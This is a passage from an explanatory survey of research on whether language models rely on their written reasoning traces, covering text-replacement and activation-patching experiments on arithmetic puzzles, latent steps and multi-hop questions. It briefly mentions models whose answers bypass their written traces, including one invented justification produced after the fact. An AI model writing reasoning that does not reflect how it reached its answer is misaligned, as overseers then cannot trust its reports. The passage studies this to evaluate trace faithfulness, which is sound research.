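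Zhu and colleagues call this a shortcut error. It usually happened when one of the factors was 0 or 1. The outcomes of all 9,999 replacements in multiplication problems were:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the simulation | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Shortcut: the model skips the written digits in an easy multiplication | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Addition: the model adds the partial products wrongly | 767 | 7.7% |
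| Reconstruction: a partial product doesn't match its digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Copying: a partial product appears wrongly in the addition | 6 | 0.1% |
| Other | 56 | 0.6% |

The shortcuts are the clearest sign of a bypass, while the addition errors are harder to interpret. The model almost never got unaltered problems wrong, so the replacement probably caused most of these errors, but the counts don't show whether the model reverted towards the original numbers or just made mistakes with unfamiliar ones. It would help to record how often the output equals the original answer, the counterfactual answer, or neither.

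The 73.8% also covers tests of very different difficulty. Some replacements changed a carry early in the trace, with many steps still to come. Others changed the product in the last line of the trace, so the model only had to copy the new number into its answer. Success on these later tests shows that the answer follows the last line, but doesn't provide evidence about the calculation.

The success rate was considerably higher on the grids, but a grid problem can also be easier to pass. In the example grid above, the second sum in the top row is 20, and the answer for the whole 5×5 grid is 498. The rule about first digits allows 20 to be replaced with 29 at most, and even then the answer is still 498, because the best path doesn't go through that cell. A model that ignored the replacement would give the same final answer as one that used it. A fair test has to leave out replacements that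 don't change the expected answer.

### How far the likeness to variables goes

A variable in a program stores a value, later instructions read it, and changing it changes their results. The altered carry in 8493×7 behaved like this in all three respects. In 7967×1000, the altered carry was stored and the next step read it, but the line that gave the partial product didn't depend on it. Multiplying by 7 requires the written digits and multiplying by 1 doesn't, so a number in a trace can act as a variable for one later step but not another, depending on how hard the step is.

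A program can also overwrite a variable, whereas a model can only add to its trace. After the replacement, the line reads "3*7=21, digit 1, carry 4", where the 4 still conflicts with the 2 in 21. A program's code determines which of the two numbers the next instruction reads, but a language model has learned which one to use from its training data, and another model might use the 21.

The general claim calls for caution because the model was fine-tuned on tens of thousands of traces in exactly the same format, all of them correct, so relying on a written carry never led to an error in training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model on two artificial tasks. Their result is strong evidence that a model can learn to use its trace as a store of variables, but much weaker evidence that models do so when they write free-form traces.

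The test also changes only the text. The model computes all the hidden states from the replaced number onwards by processing the altered text, so a success doesn't show which of them mattered or whether they held anything beyond the written numbers. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that hidden states from a trace can lead a model to the correct answer even when the trace itself is wrong, which replacing written numbers could not have revealed. Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest that hidden states can store variables when the text doesn't, and they use this to explain earlier findings that models can benefit from writing meaningless filler tokens before an answer.

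In *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, Richardson, Feng and colleagues extend the comparison by treating each reasoning step as a random variable in a program whose output is the answer. This suits a model that may write a different trace each time. But it only describes traces, and experiments are still needed to test whether a particular model uses the values it has written.

### Word problems

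Zhu and colleagues used only artificial tasks because intermediate values are difficult to identify in ordinary maths problems. Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, had already identified these values by hand for a small number of ordinary problems. He tested three models without further training: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Google's PaLM Bison. Outsiders had no access to these models' hidden states, so he could only replace text.

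Tan took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and rated the models' traces by hand. For 27 problems, all three models had written a fully correct trace. He turned each of these traces into a small causal model, a diagram in which the numbers in the question determine the intermediate values, which in turn determine the answer. This applies the approach of Geiger and colleagues to text. In a network, researchers have to search for the location that corresponds to each variable, but in a trace the location is obvious.

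One problem has a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single ones. PaLM Bison wrote that there were 6×20 = 120 raspberries in the clusters and 187 in total. Tan changed the 120 to 206, cut the trace off after that sentence and let the model continue. It wrote 206+67 = 273, as the causal model predicts.

He tried up to ten new values for each number, between 1,323 and 1,403 replacements per model. He also changed the numbers in the question itself and had the models solve the new problem from the start. On average, the answer matched the prediction in these shares of cases:

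| Model | Number changed in the question | Intermediate value changed in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| Command | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 81.1% | 80.3% |

The first column serves as a baseline because changing the question creates no contradiction, so the failures there are mostly ordinary mistakes. Command and PaLM Bison followed changes in the trace about as often as changes in the question, so most of their failures in the second column may be ordinary mistakes too. The comparison is inexact because a model that continues from the middle of a trace has fewer steps left to get wrong. For GPT-3.5, the best of the three at solving the problems, the gap between the two columns was more than 34 points.

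GPT-3.5 often continued as if the number hadn't changed. Sometimes its output flagged the change as a mistake. In one problem, four bottles of water cost $8, and Tan changed the price per bottle in the trace from $2 to $49. GPT-3.5 continued with "Oops", corrected the price to $2 and reached the original total of $13, instead of the $107 that the altered price would have given.

Tan takes both reactions as signs of an internal process that doesn't depend on the trace. That is plausible when the model silently ignores the new number, but less so when it corrects it. The division $8.00 ÷ 4 comes right before the false result, so the model could have redone it, which would mean it used the unaltered part of the trace. Models trained to write long reasoning traces also often undo such replacements, though *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found them only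 modestly better than chance, at best, at reporting that someone had altered their trace.

The choice of problems may have made a bypass more likely. All three models had solved the 27 problems without a mistake, so these were probably among the easier ones, and Tan didn't exclude those that a model could answer directly. Results also varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. GPT-3.5 followed every change to an intermediate value on two problems and none on two others. Command and PaLM Bison followed every change on one of the problems where GPT-3.5 followed none, so whether a written value matters doesn't depend on the problem alone.

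### A trace made of vectors

Text replacement is impossible in the small model that Liang and Pan studied, because each of the six latent steps it goes through before answering produces a vector instead of a word. The model has three layers, and a start marker and an end marker enclose the latent steps. In the simplest version of the task, the model receives three numbers, multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third number and adds 1 again. All results are taken modulo 50, meaning that only the remainder after division by 50 is kept. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13, and the answer is 13×5+1 = 66, or 16 modulo 50.

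The intermediate value was readable at all six latent steps. To find out whether the model used it, Liang and Pan swapped in the hidden state from a donor problem with the same third number but a different intermediate value. The donor problem with the numbers 2, 7 and 5 has an intermediate value of 15 and an answer of 26. If the swap transfers the 15, the base problem's answer should change from 16 to 26.

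Because the two problems share their third number, the counterfactual answer is the same as the donor's answer. The swap alone therefore can't show whether an intermediate value or the final answer was transferred. In another experiment, they changed the third number so that the model failed, then restored the original states at the latent steps. Accuracy didn't recover at all, so these steps don't seem to carry the third number in a usable form, and without it they are unlikely to contain the final answer.

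Liang and Pan also blocked the position that produces the answer from attending to any of the latent steps or markers except one. Together, the two experiments show how the value travels:

| Position | Answer flips to the donor's after a swap | Accuracy if the answer position can attend only here |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
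| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

Swapping the state at the start marker almost always changes the answer, but the model can hardly answer from that marker alone, so the value must reach the answer through the latent steps that follow. Swapping the state at step 5 has almost no effect, even though the model gets nearly half of its answers right when step 5 is the only step it can read.

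This is probably because the model holds several copies of the value. Each latent step builds on the ones before it, so a swap at the start also changes the later copies, while a swap at step 5 leaves the earlier copies intact for the model to use. This is the OR gate from the comparison of sufficiency and necessity. A researcher who patched only step 5 would have found a readable value with almost no effect on the answer, and might have concluded that the model didn't use its latent steps.

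The written trace kept an advantage on longer problems. With four or more operations, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable in the latent steps. On problems with up to 32 numbers, a model of the same size that wrote out every intermediate value answered all of them correctly, compared with 43.95% for the model with latent steps and 25.81% for one that answered directly. The latent steps help partly because arithmetic modulo 50 often discards information. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so most of the earlier calculation no longer affects the answer. No multiplication does this modulo 41, where the model with latent steps fell to 8.67% and the one with a written trace still got everything right.

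## Patching an intermediate value between matched arithmetic problems

Patching a hidden state is less selective than replacing one number in the text of the trace, because a hidden state encodes many things at once and the patch copies all of them from the donor run into the base run. To know what the patch changed, the researcher needs two problems that are identical except for a few numbers.

Matched pairs are easy to build from short arithmetic puzzles, which Kudo, Aoki and colleagues used in an experiment that combines probes with patches. They asked whether a model determines its answer before or after the trace begins in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), the first version of their paper. The final version appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics.

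### Choosing a task

The puzzles come in five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Example | Calculations needed | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | 1 | The puzzle gives B's value |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | 2 | The equations come in the order of solving |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | 2 | The first equation depends on the second |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | 2 | One equation is irrelevant |
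| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | 3 | The chain is longer |

Puzzles of the same level differ only in their letters, their numbers and whether they add or subtract. Each prompt begins with three solved puzzles of the same level, which show the model exactly what steps to write. With these examples, the models solved nearly every puzzle.

Ideally, the model should be able to solve the task only with a written trace, since otherwise it may reach the answer without using the trace. These puzzles meet that condition only loosely, as Kudo and colleagues report in an appendix that accuracy is 77.8% without any written steps. A stricter experiment would first have the model answer every problem without written steps, then patch only the problems it gets wrong. At that accuracy, about 440 of 2,000 problems would remain, which is still plenty.

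### Matching the two problems

The base and donor problems should share their letters, operators, order of equations and solved examples. The pair from Kudo and colleagues that has appeared in earlier sections does this at level 3:

| Part of the text | Base | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A=2+B, B=1+3; A=? | A=1+B, B=2+4; A=? |
| Trace: copy of the equations | A=2+B, B=1+3 | A=1+B, B=2+4 |
| Trace: value of B | B=4 | B=6 |
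| Trace: sum for A | A=2+B, A=2+4 | A=1+B, A=1+6 |
| Trace: answer | A=6 | A=7 |

Every value in the puzzles, including the intermediate values and the answer, is a single digit. The model can therefore write any value as one token, and a single prediction shows whether a patch has changed it. Single digits also keep the token positions aligned between the two problems. If B were 4 in one problem and 12 in the other, one trace might be a token longer, and a patch at a later position could replace the state of a digit with the state of a comma.

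Before patching, it's worth checking that the model solved both problems correctly. Kudo and colleagues found that when Llama3.2-3B got a puzzle wrong, a probe had often read the correct value of B from the hidden states at an earlier step. Such a run is a poor donor because the value in its hidden states differs from the written one, and the researcher couldn't tell which value the patch was supposed to move.

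### Finding where the values are readable

Probes can show which positions and layers are worth patching. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of position, layer and variable, using 10,000 puzzles per level, and tested it on another 2,000. If a calculation such as 1+2 occurred in the training puzzles, it didn't occur in the test puzzles, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising results. Each probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and picks the digit with the highest score:

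predicted value = argmax over digits of ( W·h(t, l) + b )

They treat a value v as computed from the first position at which a probe on any layer is more than 90% accurate:

t*(v) = min { t : max over l of accuracy(t, l, v) > 0.9 }

For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before and during the trace had these accuracies:

| Level | Value | Calculations needed | Before the trace | During the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
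| 1 | B (given) | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | A (answer) | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| 2 | A | 1 | 49.2% | 100% |
| 2 | B (answer) | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| 3 | A (answer) | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| 4 | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| 4 | C (irrelevant) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| 4 | A (answer) | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| 5 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| 5 | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| 5 | A (answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

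(Elsewhere the paper gives 100% instead of 97.4% for the level 3 answer.)

Before the trace, the probes could partly read values that take one calculation, but hardly any that take two or three. During the trace, they could read every value the answer depends on. On level 3, the probes passed the 90% mark for B in the equation that states its value ("B=4" in the base problem) and for A in the last equation ("A=6").

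Kudo and colleagues ran the level 3 test on nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and all of them showed this pattern. Linear probes could read the final answer with 17.8% to 26.0% accuracy before the trace and at least 93.2% during it. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% before the trace. Five different models are unlikely to have worked out the answer to exactly the same share of puzzles, so their probes were probably just guessing the most common digit in the test set. If so, the 17.9% for Qwen2.5-7B means that a linear probe could find almost nothing about the final answer in that model's hidden states before the trace.

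This doesn't prove that the model needs the trace, because its 77.8% accuracy without written steps suggests that it can compute the answer at the position where it has to give it. A probe on the question would miss that computation, and may have missed it on the logic task that Cox and colleagues studied.

Kudo and colleagues suggest that the low accuracy for the irrelevant C on level 4 may reflect an efficient mechanism that doesn't compute values the answer doesn't need. But before the trace, C was almost as readable (43.7%) as B (47.7%), which the answer does need. The gap widened only during the trace, where the model writes B's value and never mentions C. It seems more likely that the model starts computing both values as it reads the question, then doesn't use C any further.

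### Setting up the patches

The probes don't show whether the model uses the partly computed B from the question when it writes the trace. To test this, Kudo and colleagues patched Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 level 3 problems. They divided the hidden states into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, and replaced all the states in a block at once. A level 3 problem has nine equations (three in the question, counting "A=?", and six in the trace) and the model has 28 layers, so there are 63 blocks.

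Patching blocks takes much less computation than patching every state separately, and it can detect information that is spread over several tokens. But it is less precise, because the block for "B=4" includes both the equals sign and the digit. If the patch works, the researcher knows which equation matters but not which of these two positions.

The next choice is the target token for the forced decoding. Kudo and colleagues always took the model's most probable prediction and used three targets, which in the base trace are:

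- the 4 in "B=4"
- the 4 in "A=2+4"
- the 6 in "A=6"

Finally, the researcher has to define success before running any patches, because there are only ten digits and it is easy to explain almost any of them afterwards. Kudo and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the model predicted the donor trace's token at the target position. For the pair above, these tokens are 6, 6 and 7.

### What the answer should be after a patch

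When the target is the 4 in "B=4" or in "A=2+4", it is B's value, so the donor's token is the right one to look for. If the patch moves the donor's B into the base run, the model should predict 6.

The final answer is more complicated because it depends on two numbers, B and the number added to it, and the two problems differ in both. Kudo and colleagues don't work through the combinations, but simple arithmetic gives them:

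| What the patch moves into the base run | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 2+4 | 6 |
| Only B | 2+6 | 8 |
| Only the number added to B | 1+4 | 5 |
| Both numbers | 1+6 | 7 |
| The donor's finished answer | none | 7 |

The 8 is the counterfactual answer, and it is good evidence that the patch moved an intermediate value and that the model then calculated with it. A 7 is more ambiguous. The patch may have moved both numbers, which the model then added, or it may have moved a 7 that was already computed, leaving nothing to calculate.

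Kudo and colleagues look for the 7, which makes sense because one of their main questions is whether the model has an answer before the trace and merely repeats it at the end. If the model had stored a finished answer in the hidden states of the question tokens, patching those states should produce the donor's answer.

But if a patch at "B=4" transferred only B and the model used it perfectly, the answer would be 8, which the same criterion counts as a failure, and the recorded success rate would be zero. The patch would count as a success only for pairs that happen to add the same number to B. Those pairs are no better, because the counterfactual answer then equals the donor's answer. The swaps by Liang and Pan had this problem too.

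The remedy is to choose pairs for which all the outcomes differ. Let the base problem add a to b, and the donor problem add a′ to b′. The four possible answers are a+b, a+b′, a′+b and a′+b′, and they are all different exactly when

a ≠ a′,  b ≠ b′  and  |a − a′| ≠ |b − b′|

In the example, a and a′ differ by 1 while b and b′ differ by 2, so the pair is suitable. If the donor had B=2+3 instead of B=2+4, the pair would be unsuitable because the donor's answer would be 1+5 = 6, the same as the base answer. A patch that transferred both values would then appear to have no effect.

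The counterfactual answer must also be a single digit. Kudo and colleagues restrict every value within a problem to one digit, but combining values from two problems can still produce a larger answer. For example, a base problem with A=5+B and B=4 has the answer 9, but patching in B=6 from a donor problem would change the answer to 11.

Even an 8 can occur by chance, since a badly disrupted model that outputs random digits will produce an 8 one time in ten. Using several donors for the same base problem makes a chance match much less likely. With A=1+B in the donor and B equal to 2, 6 or 7, the counterfactual answers are 4, 8 and 9, and random digits would match all three only one time in a thousand.

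### Success rates by region

Kudo and colleagues present the success rates as colours on a scale from 0 to 1. The colours make the pattern clear but don't give exact rates. Applied to the base problem above, the results for Qwen2.5-7B, taking the best block of layers for each equation, come to this:

| Patched equation | Target: 4 in "B=4" | Target: 4 in "A=2+4" | Target: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
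| "B=1+3" in the question | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Little effect |
| "B=1+3" in the trace | Succeeds | Doesn't succeed | Doesn't succeed |
| "B=4" | Succeeds | Succeeds | Doesn't succeed |
| "A=2+4" | Comes after the target | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| "A=" at the end | Comes after the target | Comes after the target | Succeeds |

Some of these successes mean very little, because at least one block of layers is bound to succeed whenever the patched equation contains the target. In those cases, the block also contains the position that predicts the target, and patching that position in the last layer always reproduces the donor's token, as the section on hidden states explained.

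Successful patches between neighbouring steps are more informative. Patching "B=1+3" in the trace changes the value the model gives for B, patching "B=4" changes the number it puts into the sum, and patching "A=2+4" changes the answer. One would expect this if the model works through the trace step by step, taking each value from where it last appeared.

It's less clear how much of this effect is due to the hidden states themselves. Patching the lowest four layers of "B=1+3" with states from "B=2+4" is nearly equivalent to changing the text, so each patch needs the corresponding text replacement as a baseline. Kudo and colleagues list this problem of mixed content among their limitations.

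The results for the question are the main evidence against a bypass. Patching the region where the probes could read B about half the time had almost no effect on the value of B the model later predicted in the trace. The partly computed B is present in the question, but the model doesn't seem to rely on it once the trace contains its own copy of "B=1+3".

The other models, covered in the appendix, show broadly the same pattern, except that patching the question had a weak effect on B's value in the trace in the Yi, Llama and Mistral models. The effect was near zero in every Qwen model but Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

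Kudo and colleagues regard the patches as consistent with the probes, but the two disagree about which models depend most on the question. Before the trace, the probes read B with 50.5% to 67.4% accuracy in the three general Qwen models and only 28.9% to 37.4% in the Yi, Llama and Mistral models. Yet the patches showed that the Qwen models depended on the question least. A researcher who had only the probes would probably have guessed that they depended on it most.

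### Recency and restated values

Kudo and colleagues describe the pattern in the trace as a recency bias. A patch succeeds only in the same equation as the target or in the last equation that states the information needed to compute the target. For the final answer, that last equation is "A=2+4", and patching "B=4" doesn't work even though the answer depends on B.

Forced decoding explains much of this, because the fixed text between "B=4" and the answer still contains "A=2+4", with the old value of B. The model may well have used "B=4" to fill in the sum, but it can then compute the answer from the sum without using "B=4" again.

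The paper's results support this explanation. Patching "B=4" changes the model's prediction for the next number in "A=2+4" from 4 to 6, but forced decoding discards this prediction and keeps the 4 in the text. If the model continued freely, the 6 would stay, and the model would probably go on to write "A=8" because the answer depends strongly on that equation. The written B therefore affects the answer through the equation that follows, and the experimental setup blocks this effect.

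In free continuation, the effect of an early change on the answer depends on every step in between. Suppose that each of the three links, from "B=1+3" to "B=4", from "B=4" to "A=2+4", and from "A=2+4" to the answer, carried the change on 90% of problems, independently of the others. A change in "B=1+3" would then reach the answer on about 73% of problems (0.9³). Over ten such links this would fall to about 35%, so in a long trace the first steps could have only a modest effect on the answer even if each step depends strongly on the one before it.

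The success criterion probably also contributes to the recency bias. If the model always used the patched B instead of the restated 4, it would answer 8, which would still count as a failure under the paper's criterion. Kudo and colleagues also report an "unchanged rate" in the appendix, which helps distinguish patches that had no effect from those that changed the answer to something other than the donor's. But an 8 and a random error affect this rate in the same way, so the counterfactual answer needs to be counted separately.

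But part of the bias does seem to come from the model. When the researcher patches "A=2+4", the unpatched "B=4" and both equations in the question remain. The model could use any of them to get back to 6, yet its answer follows the patched equation. Similarly, patching "B=1+3" in the trace changes B even though the question contains an unpatched copy of that equation. Forced decoding can't explain this, because it keeps the older copies available. The model evidently uses the more recent copy when two conflict.

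The simplest way to measure how much the fixed text contributes is to patch "B=4", let the model continue freely, and count how often it writes "A=2+6, A=8". If it often does, the restated 4 was the main reason the patch didn't change the final answer in the original experiment. But the new answer could then come from the newly written 6 as well as from the patched states.

A shorter trace would avoid that drawback. The solved examples in the prompt could omit the line where the model substitutes B's value, so that the trace runs "A=2+B, B=1+3, B=4, A=6". With forced decoding, nothing after "B=4" would repeat the value, so the model would have to get B from "B=4", from the trace's "1+3", or from the question. If the model answered 8 after "B=4" was patched, that would show it can use the patched value directly.

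The researcher could also keep the original trace and patch "B=4" together with the second 4 in "A=2+4". If this produces an 8 more often than patching the second 4 alone, the model uses both copies. If the rates are the same, the later copy is enough. This is worth testing because patching one copy at a time can miss a value that the model stores twice, as happened with the latent steps in Liang and Pan's model.

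### From the question to the trace

Because of forced decoding, the experiment also measures only the question's direct effect on the answer, which bypasses the written steps. That effect was weak, but the question must also affect what the model writes, because the trace begins by copying the question's equations. If a researcher patched "B=1+3" in the question at a low layer and let the model write the whole trace, it would probably copy out "B=2+4", arrive at B=6 and answer 8. In the actual experiment, the trace contains "B=1+3" even when the question is patched.

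Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the link from the question to the trace, which is the one that matters in cases of backward reasoning, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented cosine. In such a case, patching the last step could still change the answer, and that would count as evidence of a faithful trace in their experiment.

On these puzzles such a case is unlikely, since the probes found almost no sign of the final answer before the trace. But a linear probe can miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form. The authors mention the general criticism of probing methods and suggest checking the results with a wider range of techniques. They also restrict their claim of a faithful trace to their controlled setting, although the abstract omits this restriction.

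The artificial format is the other main limitation. The solved examples prescribe every step, and each step repeats the values that the next one needs. A model that reads only the preceding line will do well, so a strong dependence on recent text may partly reflect what the examples taught it. For level 4, Kudo and colleagues also tried replacing the three matching examples with 50 randomly generated ones. The probes gave nearly the same results, with the final answer readable at 18.1% before the trace and 94.7% during it. But the traces still followed the same notation, and the paper reports only probe results for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the recency bias would persist.

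The paper notes that natural language has far more varied vocabulary and phrasing than its equations, and that its tasks were chosen because they presumably require step-by-step reasoning. Matched pairs would also be harder to build in ordinary text. Two sentences about different people rarely have the same number of tokens, and a name may take up several. Ordinary text also has no equivalent of 2+6 = 8 for predicting what a mixture of two problems should give, so the researcher has to find facts that combine as predictably.

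## Multi-hop questions and the entity that links the steps

The answer to a multi-hop question depends on another fact. To name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to combine the facts that the tower is in France and that France uses the euro. France appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it links the two facts, so researchers call it the bridge entity. It has the same role as B in the arithmetic puzzles.

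If r(e) stands for whatever relation r leads to from entity e, the answer is

e3 = r2(e2), where e2 = r1(e1)

Here e1 is the Eiffel Tower, r1 is "the country where it stands", e2 is France, r2 is "the currency" and e3 is the euro. If a patch replaces France with China and the model then looks up the currency, the answer should be the renminbi.

China could come from a donor question about the Great Wall. As with matched arithmetic problems, the two questions should differ in both parts, which lets the researcher tell a transferred entity from a transferred answer. Suppose the donor asks for the capital of the country where the Great Wall stands:

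| What the patch moves into the base run | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | Euro |
| Only the bridge entity, China | Renminbi |
| Only the second relation, "the capital" | Paris |
| Both, or the donor's finished answer | Beijing |

A donor question about the Brandenburg Gate would be no use here, because Germany also uses the euro.

### Finding the entity when the model writes nothing

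Most of this research concerns models that answer straight away, so the bridge entity exists only in their hidden states. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked why a model that has learned a new fact often fails to use it in multi-hop questions. They took two-hop questions from a set of about 82,000 and looked at two positions, the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity ("the country where the Eiffel Tower is located") and the last token of the prompt.

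The researchers used Patchscopes to see what a hidden state contained. This method inserts the state into a placeholder in an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue. If the model starts writing about France, the state contained information about France. The table gives the share of questions in which they found each piece of information in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and the average layer where it first appeared. The right-hand column covers questions where the model could recall each fact separately but never combined them, even in other questions with the same bridge entity.

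| Information and position | Correct answers | Consistent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, end of its phrase | 63.1%, layer 6.3 | 48.7%, layer 8.2 |
| Bridge entity, last token | 67.8%, layer 13.2 | 17.7%, layer 21.1 |
| Second relation, last token | 66.9%, layer 14.0 | 28.1%, layer 13.7 |
| Answer, last token | 56.5%, layer 18.8 | 18.3%, layer 18.0 |

The failures suggest that information about the bridge entity often doesn't reach the last token, or reaches it too late for the remaining layers to use. Copying the hidden state from the end of the phrase to the last token corrected many of these answers.

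Yao and colleagues then patched the last token to change one part of the question at a time. With the Eiffel Tower question, replacing France with China should give the renminbi, and replacing "official currency" with "capital" should give Paris. The success rates were:

| Model | Bridge entity replaced | Second relation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.35% | 56.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.29% | 55.40% |

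The bridge entity therefore has a strong effect on the answer. The rates for the relation may be lower because the words "official currency" are still in the prompt, so the layers above the patch can attend to them and recover the original relation. They can't recover "France" this way because the prompt doesn't contain that word.

The token position at which a patch works depends on the layer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) shows this with single facts, using pairs of prompts that ask for the same relation of different entities. In the early and middle layers, patching the entity's token carried over the donor's entity in 90–100% of cases, while patching the final token did so in only about 2.4%. In the late layers, the rates were 2–4% for the entity's token and 88–97% for the final token. A researcher who patched only one of these positions could easily pick layers where the patch rarely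 works and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the entity.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used donor questions whose second relation also differs from the base question's. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts, so they knew what it had seen. Each question is a sequence (e1, r1, r2). They moved a hidden state from the donor question into the base question and counted a success only if the model applied the base question's second relation to the donor's bridge entity. This worked mainly at the r1 token in the middle layers, and they chose layer 5 as their reference.

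Token order makes this result easier to interpret. The model processes r1 before r2, so the state at r1 can't contain the donor's finished answer. But in an English question such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", the second relation comes first, so a state taken from the phrase about the country could already include the euro.

Ye and colleagues also show that a bridge entity can be readable from a hidden state before the model has learned to use it in the next step. Early in training, the model had memorised its training questions but couldn't answer new combinations of the same facts. At that stage, the researchers could already read 92.1% of the bridge entities that came from facts used in the training questions, but patching almost never worked.

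Even a trained model may not go through the bridge entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. Among questions where they could read both the first bridge entity and the final answer in Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable first in 37.2% of two-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. They suggest that models sometimes recall a likely answer directly from the context, which would mean skipping the bridge entity in the hidden computation. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Patchscopes can produce common names, such as those of countries, by chance when it reads from early layers. They acknowledge this problem, although the inverted order remained after they filtered out implausible readings.

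### Reaching the same entity by another path

A hidden state that represents France also contains traces of the earlier steps, such as the tower or the word "located". If patching in a state for China changes the answer, some of this context may have contributed to the change. To separate the entity from its context, the researcher can patch in a state from a different question that involves the same entity. A state from "the currency of the country where the Louvre stands" also represents France, so moving it into the Eiffel Tower question should leave the answer at the euro. If the answer changes, the state carried something besides France that affected it.

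*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this idea to two-hop questions, replacing the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different single fact. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to chains of ten hops. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, and the model in this paper runs four layers six times. The prompt gives a starting entity and ten relations, and the model outputs only the final entity.

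Before each pass, Massoli and colleagues used probes to find how far along the chain the model had got. They then patched the position of the relation that produces the latest entity, replacing only the part of the state that identifies entities:

h ← h + P(h̃ − h)

P is a projection onto the 199 directions that the probes use to tell entities apart, out of 768. As a control, they used 199 random directions and scaled the change to the same size. The donors had a different entity at that point but the same remaining relations. These are the shares of cases in which the model gave the donor's final answer:

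| Pass before which they patched | Entity directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 20.8% |

The random directions had some effect because they also carry part of the difference between the two runs. Since the remaining relations are the same in both runs, the counterfactual answer equals the donor's answer, so a patch could also produce it by transferring the answer itself. The timing rules that out here. When the patch came before pass 4 or an earlier pass, the model almost never predicted the new answer until pass 5, and in the meantime the probes detected the donor's next entities one after another.

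When the donor state had reached the same entity by a different path, the model kept its original answer in 99.57–99.87% of cases after a swap of the entity part, and in 98.33–99.52% after a swap of the whole state. The whole-state swap is the more demanding test, because two states for the same entity should hardly differ in the directions that identify it, so replacing only those directions changes little.

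A same-entity patch would also pass this test at a position the model doesn't use. Passing is informative here only because patches with a different entity did change the answer at the same positions. The test also can't detect whether the patched state already contains the finished answer, because base and donor have the same answer. Massoli and colleagues ran these patches on one small model with 200 invented entities, so the near-perfect rates may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

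### When the model writes the entity down

All the patching results so far come from silent computation. There is much less evidence on written traces. The two main studies patched or removed parts of the model while it was writing its steps, but didn't move an entity's hidden state from one written trace to another.

Writing the bridge entity gives the model all of its layers for looking up the second fact. When it answers without writing the entity, it has to look up the country and then the currency in a single pass through its layers. In the correct answers that Yao and colleagues analysed, the bridge entity appeared at the last token around layer 13, which left 19 layers for the second fact. In the consistent failures, it appeared around layer 21, if at all, which left 11. If the model writes "France", the word becomes the input at the next position and is processed from layer 0, however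 late in the layers the model worked it out.

Liu and colleagues give a different explanation of why writing the bridge entity helps. They suggest that it enriches the context for every later token, which makes the model more likely to recall the facts that follow from the entity, but they didn't test this on written traces. The two explanations are compatible, but an experiment could distinguish them. If the benefit comes from context, writing a related word such as "Louvre" might also help the model find the currency. If the model mainly needs more layers for the second lookup, writing "France" should help much more than writing "Louvre".

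A written entity has a known position to patch. As with written numbers, the baseline is replacing the text. But the trace may repeat the name, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in France. The currency of France is the euro." If only the first "France" is patched, the model can still use the second, just as it could use the restated 4 in "A=2+4". A trace that continues with "so the currency is" avoids this.

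Names also differ in length. *Context Is King* (2026), which includes a patch on a chain of thought among its experiments, aligns the two names' tokens from the right. If the base name has three tokens and the donor name has one, the patch replaces only the last token's state. The other two keep their original states, so part of the old name may remain.

The same-entity control is especially useful in a written trace. If one trace reaches France from the Eiffel Tower and the other from the Louvre, the patched token is the same word in both, so any change in the answer must come from the context in the hidden state. If the donor also asks for the capital, an answer of Paris would show a state route, as in the arithmetic pair where B was 4 in both problems.

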